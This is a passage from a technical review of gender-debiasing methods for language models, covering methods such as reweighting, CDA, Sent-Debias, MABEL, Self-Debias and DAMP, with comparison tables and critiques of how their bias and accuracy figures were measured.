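Reweighting cut ALBERT's TPR gap by 46% and BERT's by 38%, far more than the variation between runs (at most 0.9 points for these figures). CDA pretraining alone made no clear difference. Swapping nearly removed the counterfactual gap but had little effect on the TPR gap, as Tokpo and colleagues also found. Reweighting and swapping together did well on both measures. The gaps aren't comparable with those from other studies, because Chen and colleagues kept each biography's opening sentence and blanked out only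 the job title, which made the task easier.

Unlike swapping, reweighting requires a gender label for every training biography. It also worked less well on the Jigsaw comments. Untreated BERT detected toxic comments about women less often than those about men, by 2.77 points. After reweighting, it detected those about women more often, by 2.09 points, and its counterfactual gap on toxic comments more than doubled, from 2.33 to 4.92 points. Combining reweighting with swapping reduced the detection gap to 0.56 points and the counterfactual gap to 1.08.

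These results seem to conflict with those of Steed et al. and Baksi et al., who balanced the genders in each occupation and saw almost no change. Both groups relied on the correlation between the gaps before and after balancing, which would stay high even if every gap had halved. They had also removed the pronouns first, which left fewer gender clues for balancing to counteract. Either difference could explain part of the conflict.

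### Figures copied from different experiments

Jacqueline He and colleagues compared MABEL with both kinds of method on the biographies, and in their table the task-aware methods seem to leave less bias. They ran the task-agnostic models themselves but copied the task-aware results from other papers.

| Method | Accuracy | Root-mean-square TPR gap | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.1 | 0.144 | Own experiment |
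| Sent-Debias | 83.6 | 0.144 | Own experiment |
| Context-Debias | 83.7 | 0.137 | Own experiment |
| FairFil | 83.2 | 0.142 | Own experiment |
| MABEL | 84.9 | 0.132 | Own experiment |
| INLP | 70.5 | 0.067 | Copied |
| R-LACE | 85.0 | 0.115 | Copied |
| Dissimilar adversaries | 81.1 | 0.126 | Copied |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 81.7 | 0.168 | Copied |

In the R-LACE experiments, debiasing lowered fine-tuned BERT's gap from 0.123 to 0.115, a drop of about 0.008. MABEL lowered it from 0.144 to 0.132, a drop of 0.012. R-LACE's final gap is smaller, but its starting gap was smaller too. Both drops are close to the variation between runs, so this table doesn't show which method works better.

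INLP's low accuracy suggests that its figures come from a frozen BERT, which had similar accuracy after INLP in the R-LACE experiments. Comparing INLP with a fully fine-tuned BERT mixes the effect of debiasing with that of freezing.

He et al. also report that MABEL halved the overall TPR gap, from 1.189 to 0.599 percentage points. This gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women across all occupations combined, so opposite gaps in different occupations can cancel out. The root-mean-square gap fell by only 8%.

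### Stereotypes that remain readable

Tokpo and colleagues suspected that task-agnostic methods hide stereotypes from the usual tests without removing them. To check, they built a probe:

1. Collect sentences that contain explicit gender words, such as *mother* and *king*, and extract the vectors of those words from the model.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the female words from the male ones, and test it on gender words that it hasn't seen.
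3. Apply the classifier to stereotyped words such as *nurse* and *engineer*, in sentences without gender words.
4. Record how often its answer matches the stereotype, and how far its probabilities are from 0.5 on average.

If the model encoded no stereotypes, the answers would match about half the time. The table shows results for the probe, SEAT, and two versions of the log probability score. The original version hides the gender word, and the other hides the stereotyped word. Lower is better on every measure, down to 0.5 for probe accuracy and 0 for the rest.

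| Model | SEAT effect | Log probability score, gender word hidden | Log probability score, stereotyped word hidden | Probe accuracy | Probe confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 1.675 | 1.301 | 0.886 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| BERT with CDA | 1.148 | 0.409 | 0.351 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| BERT with Context-Debias | 0.260 | 1.650 | 1.180 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| BERT with Sent-Debias | 1.675 | 0.514 | 0.322 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
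| ALBERT-large | 1.715 | 0.870 | 0.446 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| ALBERT with CDA | 1.170 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| ALBERT with Context-Debias | 0.244 | 1.343 | 0.346 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| ALBERT with Sent-Debias | 1.717 | 0.187 | 0.111 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

SEAT and the log probability score lead to opposite conclusions about Context-Debias. On BERT, it removed most of the SEAT effect but raised the log probability score from 1.301 to 1.650. Sent-Debias greatly lowered the log probability score. Its SEAT score is unchanged to three decimal places in Tokpo and colleagues' table, although they write that it got worse. For ALBERT, even the two versions of the log probability score give conflicting results for CDA and Context-Debias.

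The log probability score can also overstate how much bias Sent-Debias removes. When the blank stands for *he* or *she*, Sent-Debias subtracts the gender direction from the vector that the model uses to fill the blank. The two pronouns then get similar probabilities even if the model's association between the occupation and gender hasn't changed. Steed and colleagues used this version when they reported that Sent-Debias reduced intrinsic bias, so their experiment may have changed RoBERTa's stereotypes less than it appeared to.

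The probe matched the stereotype almost as often after Sent-Debias as before, but its confidence was only 0.02, meaning that a typical probability was 0.52 or 0.48. This low confidence offers little protection against bias, because a classifier trained on these vectors can amplify the weak signal by giving it a larger weight.

Context-Debias reduced the probe's accuracy much more. The list has 30 words with male stereotypes and 21 with female ones, so always answering "male" would give an accuracy of 0.59 if every word counted equally. An accuracy of 0.62 may therefore mean that the probe could still detect few stereotypes. As a check, Tokpo and colleagues regrouped the stereotyped words at random 100 times and compared the average accuracy with the real one. The *p*-values were below 10⁻⁴⁷, but they overstate the certainty because averaging over more regroupings lowers them without adding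 any new words. Counting how many random groupings matched the real accuracy would have been a fairer test.

Gonen and Goldberg had found the same kind of hidden association in older word vectors. Besides the projection by Bolukbasi and colleagues, they tested GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors that concentrate gender in the last number, then drops that number. A classifier could still predict words' original gender leanings from the GN-GloVe vectors with 96.5% accuracy, compared with 98.7% for ordinary vectors. They also counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards men. The correlation between this count and the occupation's own original leaning was 0.792 with GN-GloVe and 0.820 without it.

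Their classifier learned from stereotyped words, so it could label *nurse* correctly just because the word was close to *receptionist*. Tokpo and colleagues' probe learned only from explicitly gendered words such as *mother* and *queen*, so it could detect the stereotype of *nurse* only if the model still represented *nurse* somewhat like those words. That similarity is a more direct link to gender.

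Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could exploit hidden associations, but they didn't train one. The classifiers trained by Tokpo and colleagues give little support to the idea that these associations explain the gap. Of the four versions of BERT, the Context-Debias version made stereotypes the hardest to detect, yet it had the largest TPR gap on the original biographies. In ALBERT, CDA reduced the probe's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.63, but the gap rose slightly. Hidden stereotypes may contribute to the gap, but these results fit better with the biographies being its main source.

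### A fair classifier on an unchanged encoder

Task-aware debiasing can be shallow as well. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on scrubbed or balanced biographies. They then froze the encoder and trained a new output layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. The new classifier should still be fairer than an untreated one if debiasing had changed the representations, but the bias should return if it had changed only the output layer.

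The table gives the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its share of women, averaged over ten runs. Higher compression again means gender is easier to read from the encoder.

| Biographies used for fine-tuning | Compression | Correlation, first classifier | Correlation, new output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
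| Balanced by undersampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Undersampling produced by far the fairest classifier, but most of the bias returned with the new output layer. Undersampling also worked without changing the encoder. When Orgad and colleagues froze the pretrained RoBERTa and trained only the output layer on undersampled biographies, the correlation was 0.15. Scrubbing had a smaller but lasting effect. It made gender much harder to read from the encoder, yet the correlation stayed at 0.70, so removing gender information again did little for fairness.

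Whether undersampling is mainly cosmetic, as they describe it, depends on the measure and on how a developer uses the model. Another of their measures compares how often a given prediction is correct for women and for men. With a new output layer, the difference was still only 1.32 for the undersampled model, compared with 9.70 for the untreated one. A developer who keeps the original output layer also keeps its fairer predictions. The problem arises when someone reuses the encoder for another task, as Jin and colleagues proposed.

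In coreference resolution, gender-swapped training data changed the encoder more and reduced the WinoBias gap from 6.63 to 2.30 points of F1. More than half of this improvement remained with a new output layer trained on ordinary data. The gap was then 3.67, compared with 6.07 for the untreated model.

### Using both kinds of method

Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining task-agnostic debiasing with other measures, but their evidence that this reduces the TPR gap is weak. On the biographies, adding CDA pretraining to swapped task data lowered the gap by only 0.006 for both BERT and ALBERT. With the same CDA version of ALBERT, Chen and colleagues found a slightly larger gap than with swapping alone. Both differences are small enough to be random variation. The evidence is stronger for counterfactual fairness, where combining Sent-Debias with scrubbed or swapped data gave the best results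 on the biographies for both models.

He et al. suggest pairing MABEL with a task-aware method, but they didn't test it. In 2026, Parihar et al. compared Context-CDA on BERT with MABEL, INLP, Sent-Debias and Self-Debias, which lowers the probability of text that fits a description of unwanted behaviour. They didn't include scrubbed, swapped or reweighted task data, so their comparison doesn't show whether task-agnostic or task-aware methods leave less bias.

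Larger models provide some evidence for task-agnostic debiasing. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) debiased versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi with a method called FACU, which trains a model to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment or credit risk from written descriptions of people.

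FACU improved 23 of 27 fairness scores without any change to the task data. On equalised odds, which compares true and false positive rates between men and women, it did better than swapping in seven of nine cases. Combining FACU with swapping was best or tied for best of the three approaches in six of the nine. But on the German Credit data, FACU nearly doubled Llama's difference in equalised odds, from 0.130 to 0.240, whereas swapping reduced it to 0.079.

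Several differences could explain why debiasing carried over better here than in BERT. Fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights and left most of the debiased model unchanged. The debiasing questions were about money, a subject close to that of the tasks. The descriptions state each person's sex outright and consist of a few standard facts, so they offer fewer indirect clues to gender than a biography does.

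## What does debiasing cost in accuracy and useful knowledge?

Most debiasing methods lower BERT's scores on standard language tests by less than three points, and some don't lower them at all. But these tests rarely depend on gender. On a test that does, the CDA models of Webster and colleagues scored about a third lower than the untreated models. ALBERT's scores sometimes fall much more than BERT's after the same treatment.

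### Five methods on four models

Meade and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how debiasing affects performance. They applied CDA, dropout, INLP, Sent-Debias and Self-Debias to BERT-base, ALBERT-base, RoBERTa-base and the small GPT-2. They measured bias with SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, then tested how well each model still predicted words and learned new tasks. For CDA and dropout, they continued training for only 2,000 steps, on a tenth of English Wikipedia.

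The usual measure of word prediction is perplexity, which assumes a model that predicts each word from the ones before it. BERT uses the words on both sides, so Meade and colleagues used the pseudo-perplexity that Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Masked Language Model Scoring*. It hides one token at a time, and for a text of *N* tokens it is

PPPL = exp( −(1/*N*) Σₜ log *P*(*wₜ*, given the other tokens in the sentence) ).

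A model that gives every hidden token a probability of 0.25 has a pseudo-perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Scores are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, so BERT's can't be compared with ALBERT's. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) also found that the measure gives overly good scores to words missing from the vocabulary, which the model reads in pieces.

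To test how well the models learn new tasks, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned them on all nine language-understanding tasks in GLUE, including CoLA (grammatical judgements) and RTE (entailment). The stereotype scores in the table are for gender, and the ideal is 50. Higher language and GLUE scores are better. Meade and colleagues give no pseudo-perplexities for ALBERT.

| Model | SEAT effect | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | Language score | Pseudo-perplexity | GLUE average |
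|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.28 | 57.25 | 84.17 | 4.47 | 77.74 |
| BERT, CDA | 0.722 | 59.61 | 56.11 | 83.08 | 4.10 | 77.52 |
| BERT, dropout | 0.765 | 60.66 | 55.34 | 83.04 | 4.20 | 76.28 |
| BERT, INLP | 0.204 | 57.25 | 51.15 | 80.63 | 6.15 | 76.76 |
| BERT, Sent-Debias | 0.434 | 59.37 | 52.29 | 84.20 | 4.48 | 77.81 |
| BERT, Self-Debias | – | 59.34 | 52.29 | 84.09 | 5.49 | – |
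| ALBERT | 0.623 | 59.93 | 48.09 | 89.77 | – | 79.10 |
| ALBERT, CDA | 0.953 | 55.85 | 49.24 | 77.11 | – | 78.08 |
| ALBERT, dropout | 0.697 | 58.40 | 51.53 | 77.05 | – | 73.44 |
| ALBERT, INLP | 0.345 | 58.05 | 47.33 | 86.58 | – | 79.82 |
| ALBERT, Sent-Debias | 0.352 | 58.38 | 47.33 | 88.98 | – | 78.46 |
| ALBERT, Self-Debias | – | 61.52 | 45.04 | 89.54 | – | – |

INLP reduced BERT's bias scores the most but also harmed its word predictions the most. The typical probability BERT assigned to a correct token fell from 0.22 to 0.16. Replacing enough of BERT's answers with coin flips to lower its language score to 80.63 would also have improved its StereoSet stereotype score, lowering it to about 59.2. The stereotype score fell further, to 57.25, so random damage would account for only about a third of the improvement.

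CDA and dropout raised BERT's SEAT effect but improved its pseudo-perplexity. Meade and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra training on Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test text, so the improvement isn't evidence that the two methods are harmless.

BERT's average GLUE score stayed within 1.5 points of the original after every debiasing method. INLP lowered the average by one point, entirely because of WNLI, a pronoun task with only 71 test examples. BERT scored 43.66 on WNLI before INLP and 32.86 afterwards, both worse than guessing. Excluding WNLI, BERT averages 82.2 with INLP and 82.0 without it. There is stronger evidence that dropout hurts performance, because it lowered BERT's CoLA score from 55.9 to 49.8.

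Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn whatever the task requires, even if debiasing removed it. That would explain the steady GLUE scores, but a model can relearn a stereotype in the same way.

### ALBERT's larger losses

CDA and dropout each lowered ALBERT's language score by more than 12 points. Dropout also lowered its GLUE average by 5.7 points, mostly because CoLA fell from 55.5 to 12.4 and RTE from 71.4 to 56.6. These scores are averages of three runs, and one or two of the CoLA runs may have failed outright.

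CDA and dropout lowered ALBERT's language score by almost the same amount, and they have little in common except continued training. That training is therefore a more likely cause of the drop than gender swapping. RoBERTa had the same training and lost only 0.1 points. ALBERT may be more easily damaged because its layers share one set of weights. Meade and colleagues didn't train a copy of ALBERT on unchanged text, which would have tested whether continued training alone lowers the score.

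The damage also casts doubt on ALBERT's apparent gain from CDA. After CDA, the model's StereoSet stereotype score averaged 56.86 and its language score 78.30 over three random seeds. Replacing 29% of the original model's answers with coin flips would give the same language score and a stereotype score of 57.07, so random damage could account for nearly all of the improvement.

### Self-Debias and its limits

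Meade and colleagues judged Self-Debias the strongest of the five methods. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) introduced it in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, after finding that large language models can often recognise undesirable text. It needs no word list and no training:

1. Record the probability *p*(*w*) that the model gives each word *w* for a blank.
2. Put a sentence in front of the text saying that what follows discriminates against people because of their gender, and record the new probability *p*′(*w*).
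3. Compute Δ(*w*) = *p*(*w*) − *p*′(*w*), which is negative for words that the added sentence makes more likely.
4. Multiply *p*(*w*) by α(*w*), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The factor is

α(*w*) = 1 if Δ(*w*) ≥ 0, and exp(λ Δ(*w*)) otherwise.

Suppose the model fills a blank in a sentence about a nurse, giving *she* a probability of 0.60, *he* 0.30 and all other words 0.10. The added sentence changes the probability of *she* to 0.62 and of *he* to 0.28. For *she*, Δ is −0.02, and with λ = 50, the value Schick and colleagues used for BERT, α is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. After rescaling, *she* has a probability of 0.36 and *he* 0.48. A shift of two percentage points was enough to make *he* more likely than *she*, so the method can easily overshoot.

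Schick and colleagues lowered the CrowS-Pairs gender score from 58.0 to 51.9 for BERT-base, but only from 55.3 to 54.2 for BERT-large. With the same λ, RoBERTa-large's pseudo-perplexity rose from 8.6 to 9.7. Setting λ to 10 limited the rise to 8.8 but improved the bias scores less.

The argument for calling Self-Debias the strongest method is that it consistently improved both stereotype scores for gender, race and religion on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. CDA did the same on BERT but not on the other two models. For gender alone, INLP had better scores than Self-Debias on all three models. Meade and colleagues also say Self-Debias had minimal impact on language modelling, but it raised BERT's pseudo-perplexity by 23%.

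On ALBERT, Self-Debias moved both gender scores further from 50. The survey says that ALBERT's CrowS-Pairs scores improved throughout, but its appendix contradicts this. ALBERT's small size may be one reason for the worse gender scores. In Schick and colleagues' tests, the smallest GPT-2 was no better than chance at recognising undesirable text, and ALBERT-base has far fewer weights.

Self-Debias can't help a fine-tuned classifier because it adjusts only the final word probabilities and leaves BERT's weights and vectors unchanged. A classifier discards the part of BERT that predicts words and works from the vectors.

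### MABEL on GLUE

The MABEL paper's GLUE averages exclude WNLI, so they are higher than those of Meade and colleagues. The second row of the table shows BERT trained first on the inference datasets that MABEL takes its sentence pairs from.

| Model | CoLA | RTE | Average of eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.5 | 65.0 | 81.8 |
| BERT with inference training | 58.6 | 69.0 | 82.1 |
| Sent-Debias | 50.5 | 63.2 | 79.4 |
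| Context-Debias | 55.2 | 57.0 | 79.4 |
| FairFil | 55.5 | 63.2 | 80.9 |
| MABEL | 57.8 | 64.3 | 82.0 |

MABEL kept BERT's accuracy on average. On RTE, it scored 0.7 points below BERT, while ordinary training on natural language inference added four points, so MABEL's objective may lose some of the benefit of its training data. However, RTE has only 277 test examples, so four points is 11 answers.

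The two studies disagree about Sent-Debias. He et al. found a loss of 2.4 points, while Meade et al. report an average of 82.0 on the same eight tasks with and without it. A two-point difference between methods can evidently come from how each team implements and trains them. Kaneko and Bollegala's own paper on Context-Debias also reports a small average loss for BERT, but a large one for ALBERT and RoBERTa.

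### Do the benchmarks look in the right place?

If debiasing mainly affects sentences about men, women and occupations, an average over all sentences will understate the damage. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on the nine GLUE tasks with CDA, dropout or Context-Debias, then separately scored the test examples that contain female words, male words or occupations. The table shows the changes in points from the original model, averaged over the nine tasks.

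| Method | All examples | Female words | Male words | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | −1.03 | −1.64 | −1.23 | −1.09 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | −0.59 | −0.52 | −0.59 |
| Context-Debias | −0.30 | −0.63 | −0.52 | −0.52 |

In all 27 combinations of task and method, the result was worse for examples with female words than overall. The gap was largest for CDA on CoLA, where the score fell by 1.36 points overall and by 3.42 on sentences with female words. Kaneko and colleagues also varied the share of examples whose gender they swapped, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On the three largest tasks, the losses on gendered examples grew with that share, while the overall score fluctuated on two of them.

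The counts behind these subsets look wrong, however. By Kaneko and colleagues' figures, male words appear in 90% of the examples in MNLI, 98% in QNLI and 100% in WNLI. Ordinary English doesn't mention men that often. A search that matched parts of words, such as *he* in *the* and *her* in *there*, would give figures like these. Even if the counts are right, one result is hard to believe. With Context-Debias, accuracy on QNLI rose by 0.25 points overall but fell by 0.06 on the examples with male words, so accuracy on the other 92 examples would have had to rise by 18 points.

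Benchmark averages probably understate the damage, since losses grow as swapping increases. But the corrected losses still average less than two points, and these experiments can't show what the model got wrong.

### Does a debiased model still know who gave birth?

*DiFair* (2023) tests directly for knowledge about gender. Its 2,506 sentences come mostly from Wikipedia, with some from Reddit, and each has one blank. In 984 of them, the context determines the gender, as when the missing person "gave birth to a daughter" or "the lady made [blank] Spurs debut". In the other 1,522, nothing indicates gender, as when someone argued that two waves of immigrants populated Japan. Two annotators sorted the sentences independently, and the dataset excludes those they disagreed on.

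For each sentence, let *m* be the probability of the model's most likely male word and *f* that of its most likely female word. The scores are

- specific score = mean of |*m* − *f*| over sentences with a clear gender;
- neutral score = 1 − mean of |*m* − *f*| over sentences without one;
- combined score = 2 × specific × neutral / (specific + neutral).

A model that always gave *he* and *she* the same probability would have a perfect neutral score, but its specific and combined scores would both be 0. A human annotator reached a combined score of 93.85. All the scores below are percentages.

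| Model | Specific | Neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.95 | 63.66 | 60.67 |
| CDA | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 |
| Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 |
| Context-Debias | 59.41 | 60.52 | 59.96 |
| ADELE | 34.32 | 80.21 | 48.08 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 |
| BERT-large | 65.22 | 58.42 | 61.63 |
| CDA | 44.09 | 84.65 | 57.98 |
| Dropout | 19.20 | 91.22 | 31.72 |
| ALBERT-large | 42.36 | 91.03 | 57.82 |
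| CDA | 25.98 | 93.13 | 40.62 |
| Dropout | 50.10 | 70.98 | 58.74 |

The treated versions of BERT-large and ALBERT-large are the public models from Webster and colleagues. In their tests, CDA lowered these models' accuracy by at most one point. On DiFair, it lowered the specific score by 21 points for BERT-large and 16 for ALBERT-large. BERT-large also became much more neutral, but ALBERT-large's neutral score was already 91 and rose only two points.

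With CDA, BERT-large's specific score fell from 70.2 to 61.6 on sentences where another pronoun reveals the gender, from 60.8 to 31.1 on those with a biological clue, such as childbirth, and from 62.4 to 38.3 on those where the only clue is a name. This may be because CDA swaps all the pronouns in a sentence together, so *he* still goes with *his*, but also creates sentences in which men give birth. Webster and colleagues' word list also had no names, so CDA puts *Penelope* with *he* as often as with *she*. A better word list and a filter for biological statements might therefore avoid some of the loss.

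Dropout removed most of BERT-large's specific score but had the opposite effect on ALBERT-large, making its gender predictions more decisive in every kind of sentence, including those where they should have been neutral.

The scores are flawed because |*m* − *f*| ignores which gender the model favors. A model that gave all its probability to the male word in a sentence about giving birth would get a perfect score for that sentence. The specific score therefore measures how strongly a model favors one gender, not how often it favors the correct one. It also falls when the model fails to predict a gendered word for the blank. This happened with untreated ALBERT-base, which had the highest neutral score of all (95.66) but a specific score of only 25.26. For one sentence in ten, its top ten predictions included no gendered word. The CDA models don't have this problem. BERT-large's top ten predictions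 include a gendered word 97% of the time with or without CDA, so CDA seems to have weakened its knowledge of gender in particular.

DiFair is in English and compares only male and female words, so it can't show whether a model handles *they* correctly.

### Is some loss inevitable?

In *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue that it isn't. They locate gender bias in two parts of a model, the fixed vectors of its words (*x*) and its layers (*k*). If *Y* is the probability of predicting a man, and *x*₀ and *k*₀ are what the parts would be without bias, the total bias is

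*E*[*Y* | *x*, *k*] − *E*[*Y* | *x*₀, *k*₀] = (*E*[*Y* | *x*, *k*] − *E*[*Y* | *x*₀, *k*]) + (*E*[*Y* | *x*₀, *k*] − *E*[*Y* | *x*₀, *k*₀]).

The first bracket is the bias due to the word vectors and the second is the bias due to the layers. Suppose a model predicts *he* with probability 0.80 after *doctor*. If an unbiased vector for *doctor* would lower this to 0.65, and unbiased layers would lower it further to 0.50, each part contributes 0.15. Liu and colleagues propose removing only the bias due to the word vectors. In their view, other methods lose accuracy because they alter the layers.

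The equation is always true because it subtracts a term and adds it back, so it isn't evidence that changing the word vectors is harmless. The layers learned to work with the old vectors, and changing them could make the model less accurate. The method, DAMP, also departs slightly from the argument. It adjusts each occupation's vector until *he* and *she* are equally likely, with a penalty for moving the vector far. In the example, it would aim for 0.50 instead of 0.65, so the new vector would also have to compensate for the bias in the layers.

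They tested DAMP on four sizes of GPT-2. Each cell gives the score before and after.

| GPT-2 | Perplexity | StereoSet score, gender and occupation | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.2 → 26.3 | 55.8 → 49.0 | 73.0 → 73.1 |
| Medium | 18.5 → 36.9 | 53.7 → 46.3 | 76.9 → 76.8 |
| Large | 16.4 → 16.5 | 52.1 → 50.0 | 78.5 → 78.7 |
| XL | 14.8 → 15.0 | 55.1 → 51.0 | – |

Three of the models lost very little. The medium model's perplexity doubled, and its stereotype score ended as far from 50 as it started. The bias results are also weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with a test of only 57 items, on which the XL model's improvement would amount to two answers. The comparison with other methods is unreliable because Liu and colleagues report a perplexity of 67 quadrillion for the small GPT-2 with INLP, whereas Meade and colleagues measured 42.5.

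For BERT, MABEL is better evidence that debiasing doesn't have to cause a large loss, since it reduced several kinds of bias while maintaining the average GLUE score. He et al. didn't test it on DiFair, so the debiased model may still have lost knowledge that GLUE doesn't test.

### When lower accuracy is only a lost stereotype

Task-aware methods change the classifier's decisions directly, and the measured loss of accuracy varies widely. On the biographies, R-LACE lowered a frozen BERT's accuracy by 0.2 points, while INLP lowered it by seven. A classifier can lose accuracy without losing useful knowledge, because one that stops treating "he" as a clue to *surgeon* will score lower on test data in which most surgeons are men.

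To separate the two kinds of loss, let *s* be the share of test cases that fit the stereotype, such as male surgeons and female nurses. If accuracy is *a* on these cases and *b* on the rest, then

overall accuracy = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

Suppose 80% of the test cases fit the gender stereotype, and a classifier gets 90% of those right but only 60% of the others. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. A debiased classifier that gets 80% right in both groups has an accuracy of 80%, an apparent drop of four points. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of case, debiasing would have raised accuracy from 75% to 80%. If debiasing had instead damaged the classifier's general ability, accuracy would have fallen in both groups, and so on any mix of the two.

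On the WinoBias sentences that require world knowledge, MABEL's score fell by 1.6 points where the answer fits the stereotype and rose by 7.3 where it doesn't, so the model mostly lost a stereotype. On the sentences that can be resolved through grammar, FairFil's scores fell by 3.3 and 4.8 points, which is real damage. INLP's seven-point drop on the biographies also looks like damage, because R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers just as well with a much smaller drop.

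Some associations are hard to classify as either bias or useful knowledge. *DiFair* found that most models lean more towards one gender when a neutral sentence has an earlier date, and that CDA largely removes this tendency from BERT-large. The paper counts the tendency as bias. But most journal editors in 1800 were men, so a historian restoring damaged documents might want a model that takes the date into account, while a recruiter would not.
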